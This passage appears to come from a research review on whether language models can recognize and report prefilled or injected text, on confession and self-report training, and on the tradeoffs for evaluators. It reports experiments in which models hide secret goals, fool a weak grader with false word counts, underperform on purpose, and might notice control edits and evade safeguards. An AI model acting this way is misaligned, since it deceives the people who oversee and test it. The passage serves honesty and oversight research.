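Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that models trained to detect injected concepts did not resist them better. Their best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts with no false alarms, yet after training, all five models they tested for resistance were more likely to give the wrong answer that the injection favored. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the rise came from the trained models staying fluent. Under the strongest injection, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent and so couldn't give the intended wrong answer.

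Their models' skill was also narrow. One model detected injections made by a new method only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones it was trained on. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a similar limit in models trained to report their own low-level internal signals. The training carried over to new token positions, but not to neurons or layers that the researchers had left out of it.

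Refusal training may interfere with honest reports. Removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated the recognition gap for prefills, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that it made models better at detecting injected concepts. The paper hypothesizes that models learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit suppresses accurate reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such tests, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A developer would therefore want to train away the blanket denials while keeping refusals of harmful requests. Finetuning models to prefer answers that acknowledge internal states might do this, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that it also improved detection.

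### Warning the model in advance

A developer can also warn the model without retraining it. Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text to commit it to positions it wouldn't endorse, and told it to continue as normal if the text sounded like its own. This warning raised both detection and resistance.

The warning does seem to have improved Opus's detection of tampering. If it had only made Opus more suspicious, false reports of tampering should have become much more common, but they stayed rare. The gain in resistance is harder to interpret, because Opus also became less willing to stand by answers it had really given.

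In the default test, Opus was close to chance at detecting fabricated earlier turns that opposed its preference. Its balanced accuracy rose to about 70% when the question explained how prefills work or when Opus could reason before answering.

A warning works only if someone trustworthy controls the instructions. A company could use one to protect a chatbot whose conversation history might have been edited. But a person who runs an open model can write both the opening and the instructions, and would leave the warning out. They might also tell the model that its own refusal was planted. A model trained to disown text it didn't write could be more likely to believe this, and researchers would need to test for that before relying on such training.

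### Training models to admit failures

Researchers have made more progress in training models to report their own mistakes and misconduct. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used 385 school-level questions, each paired once with a correct answer and once with a false one, to train GPT-4.1 to respond honestly when a user asked whether the answer was true. They then gave the model goals to keep secret, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider. When asked about a hidden objective, the trained model almost always admitted having one, while the original model always denied it.

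One variation comes close to training on imposed conclusions. The researchers planted the false answers and trained the model only to admit them, whereas in the main version it also learned to write them. With this change, the model detected far fewer secret goals on two of the four tasks and revealed no details of them on any. Telling the model to answer falsely, which made the planted answers more like something it would write, partly restored the effect. The researchers suggest that learning to give false answers makes a model worse at admitting them, so the admission training has more to correct.

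Training a model to admit planted errors therefore seems to be a poor way to teach general honesty. The experiment doesn't show whether such training helps a model flag a prefill. It could make flagging less likely, because the model learned to say that its previous response was false, which treats the planted answer as its own. Training a model to flag prefills would have to teach it to say that someone else supplied the answer.

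OpenAI has developed a related method in which a model writes a confession after its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the company's original paper, explains that the model uses the confession to list what a good answer should have done and say whether it did it. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

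The method relies on honesty being the easier way to earn the reward for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. If such an admission convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

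In one experiment, the researchers used the same weak judge to grade answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths and learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts beside them. It still learned to admit these failures in its confessions with nearly 100% accuracy. In later tests of other bad behavior, training made models more likely to admit that they had failed an objective, although results varied and got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance.

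Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether confessions are less accurate for transcripts that another model wrote. Confessions may well miss an imposed conclusion. Models confess less reliably when they are confused than when they misbehave intentionally, and a model that mistakes a planted verdict for its own is confused in this sense. A good argument for blockbusters may also meet every objective on the list, in which case the model has nothing to confess unless the format requires it to say who chose the verdict.

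Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, train agents to report their own misconduct so that people can oversee them. Nguyen and colleagues cite that work but write that no one had systematically tested whether models recognize replies compromised by a prefill. So neither confessions nor self-report training appears to have been properly tested on imposed conclusions. Such a test would have an advantage over most honesty training, because the experimenter plants the text and knows exactly which words the model did not write.

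Developers would also have to reward the flag directly. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Every run started from a model that already admitted some of its failures. Afterward, the runs solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Use of a harmless stock phrase varied just as widely when nothing in training determined when to use it. When a marker in the prompt determined when to use the phrase, 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end. An instruction to flag imposed text "when appropriate" could therefore produce very different models from the same training procedure.

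Feng and colleagues also found that how consistently the model admitted failure depended more on whether they started the admission for it than on whether they told it that a checker had rejected its answer. An imposed opening can make a model admit failure more consistently, but an admission that someone else began is weaker evidence that the model would have reported the failure itself.

### Honesty with users and the needs of testing

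G. and Lindsey say that a model that reliably recognizes foreign text could be more honest with users but harder for evaluators to test. The internal signs that a prefill is foreign could support a defense against attacks, but those signs also mean that a model may behave differently after a prefill than it naturally would.

The case for flags is strongest where readers can't see how an answer was produced. A flag could warn a customer about a planted recommendation or help an investigator who has only the transcript of a harmful conversation. It would also make readers less likely to mistake a justification written to support an imposed conclusion for the model's own judgment.

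This training could make evaluations less reliable, however, because a model that recognizes a prefill may behave well only for that reason. Wang and colleagues add that some methods for controlling untrusted models edit or replace their outputs. A model that noticed the edits could learn which safeguards were in use and try to evade them.

Auditors also use prefills to get models to reveal information. Li and colleagues started the answers of an untrained Claude Sonnet 4 as if it were about to disclose its secret goal, and it revealed every detail on all four tasks. When they also gave it an innocent cover story, it mentioned that story in almost every trial and revealed 40 to 48% less of the true goal on three of the tasks. It often added invented details to the cover story, then told the truth at the end. This method would be less effective on a model that disowned the opening, but auditors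 already can't assume that the answers it produces are true.

Avoiding training models to flag imposed conclusions wouldn't preserve prefill tests indefinitely, because ordinary training already teaches models some ability to recognize text they didn't write. G. and Lindsey compared versions of the open model OLMo-3 32B from different stages of training. The base model was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading text from other models. Supervised finetuning created a difference in certainty within the assistant's turn, DPO extended it to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning widened it.

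Evaluators are worse off when a model notices planted text but doesn't report it, because they may mistake its reaction to the test for its normal behavior. If the model reports what it noticed, they can analyze that trial separately. This is a reason to train models to answer truthfully when asked about the source of their words, without also training them to interrupt or change course whenever they suspect a prefill. This separation may be hard to achieve, since Nguyen and colleagues found that training only the answer still changed how models continued a prefill.

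One compromise is to put the honest reporter in a separate set of weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona in an add-on that developers switch off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change the main model's behavior. This should avoid the rise in attack success if the add-on is off when the model writes its reply. Li and colleagues similarly had the finetuned copy of GPT-4.1 answer questions about transcripts from the original. The copy detected secret goals slightly less well, recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by cover stories, though it still did much better than the original model. Neither arrangement has been tested on prefills, and a user would get no warning unless someone ran the reporter.

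Another compromise is for a company to label the supplied words for readers but leave them unmarked in the text that the model receives. The model wouldn't have to recognize anything, because the software that runs it can distinguish the tokens the model generated from those someone supplied. Evaluators could keep using prefills, and readers would have a more reliable record than the model's own report. The label would be missing whenever someone ran an open model without it or copied the answer elsewhere. It also wouldn't show what the model would have concluded by itself, but the company could find that out by asking the same question without the prefill.
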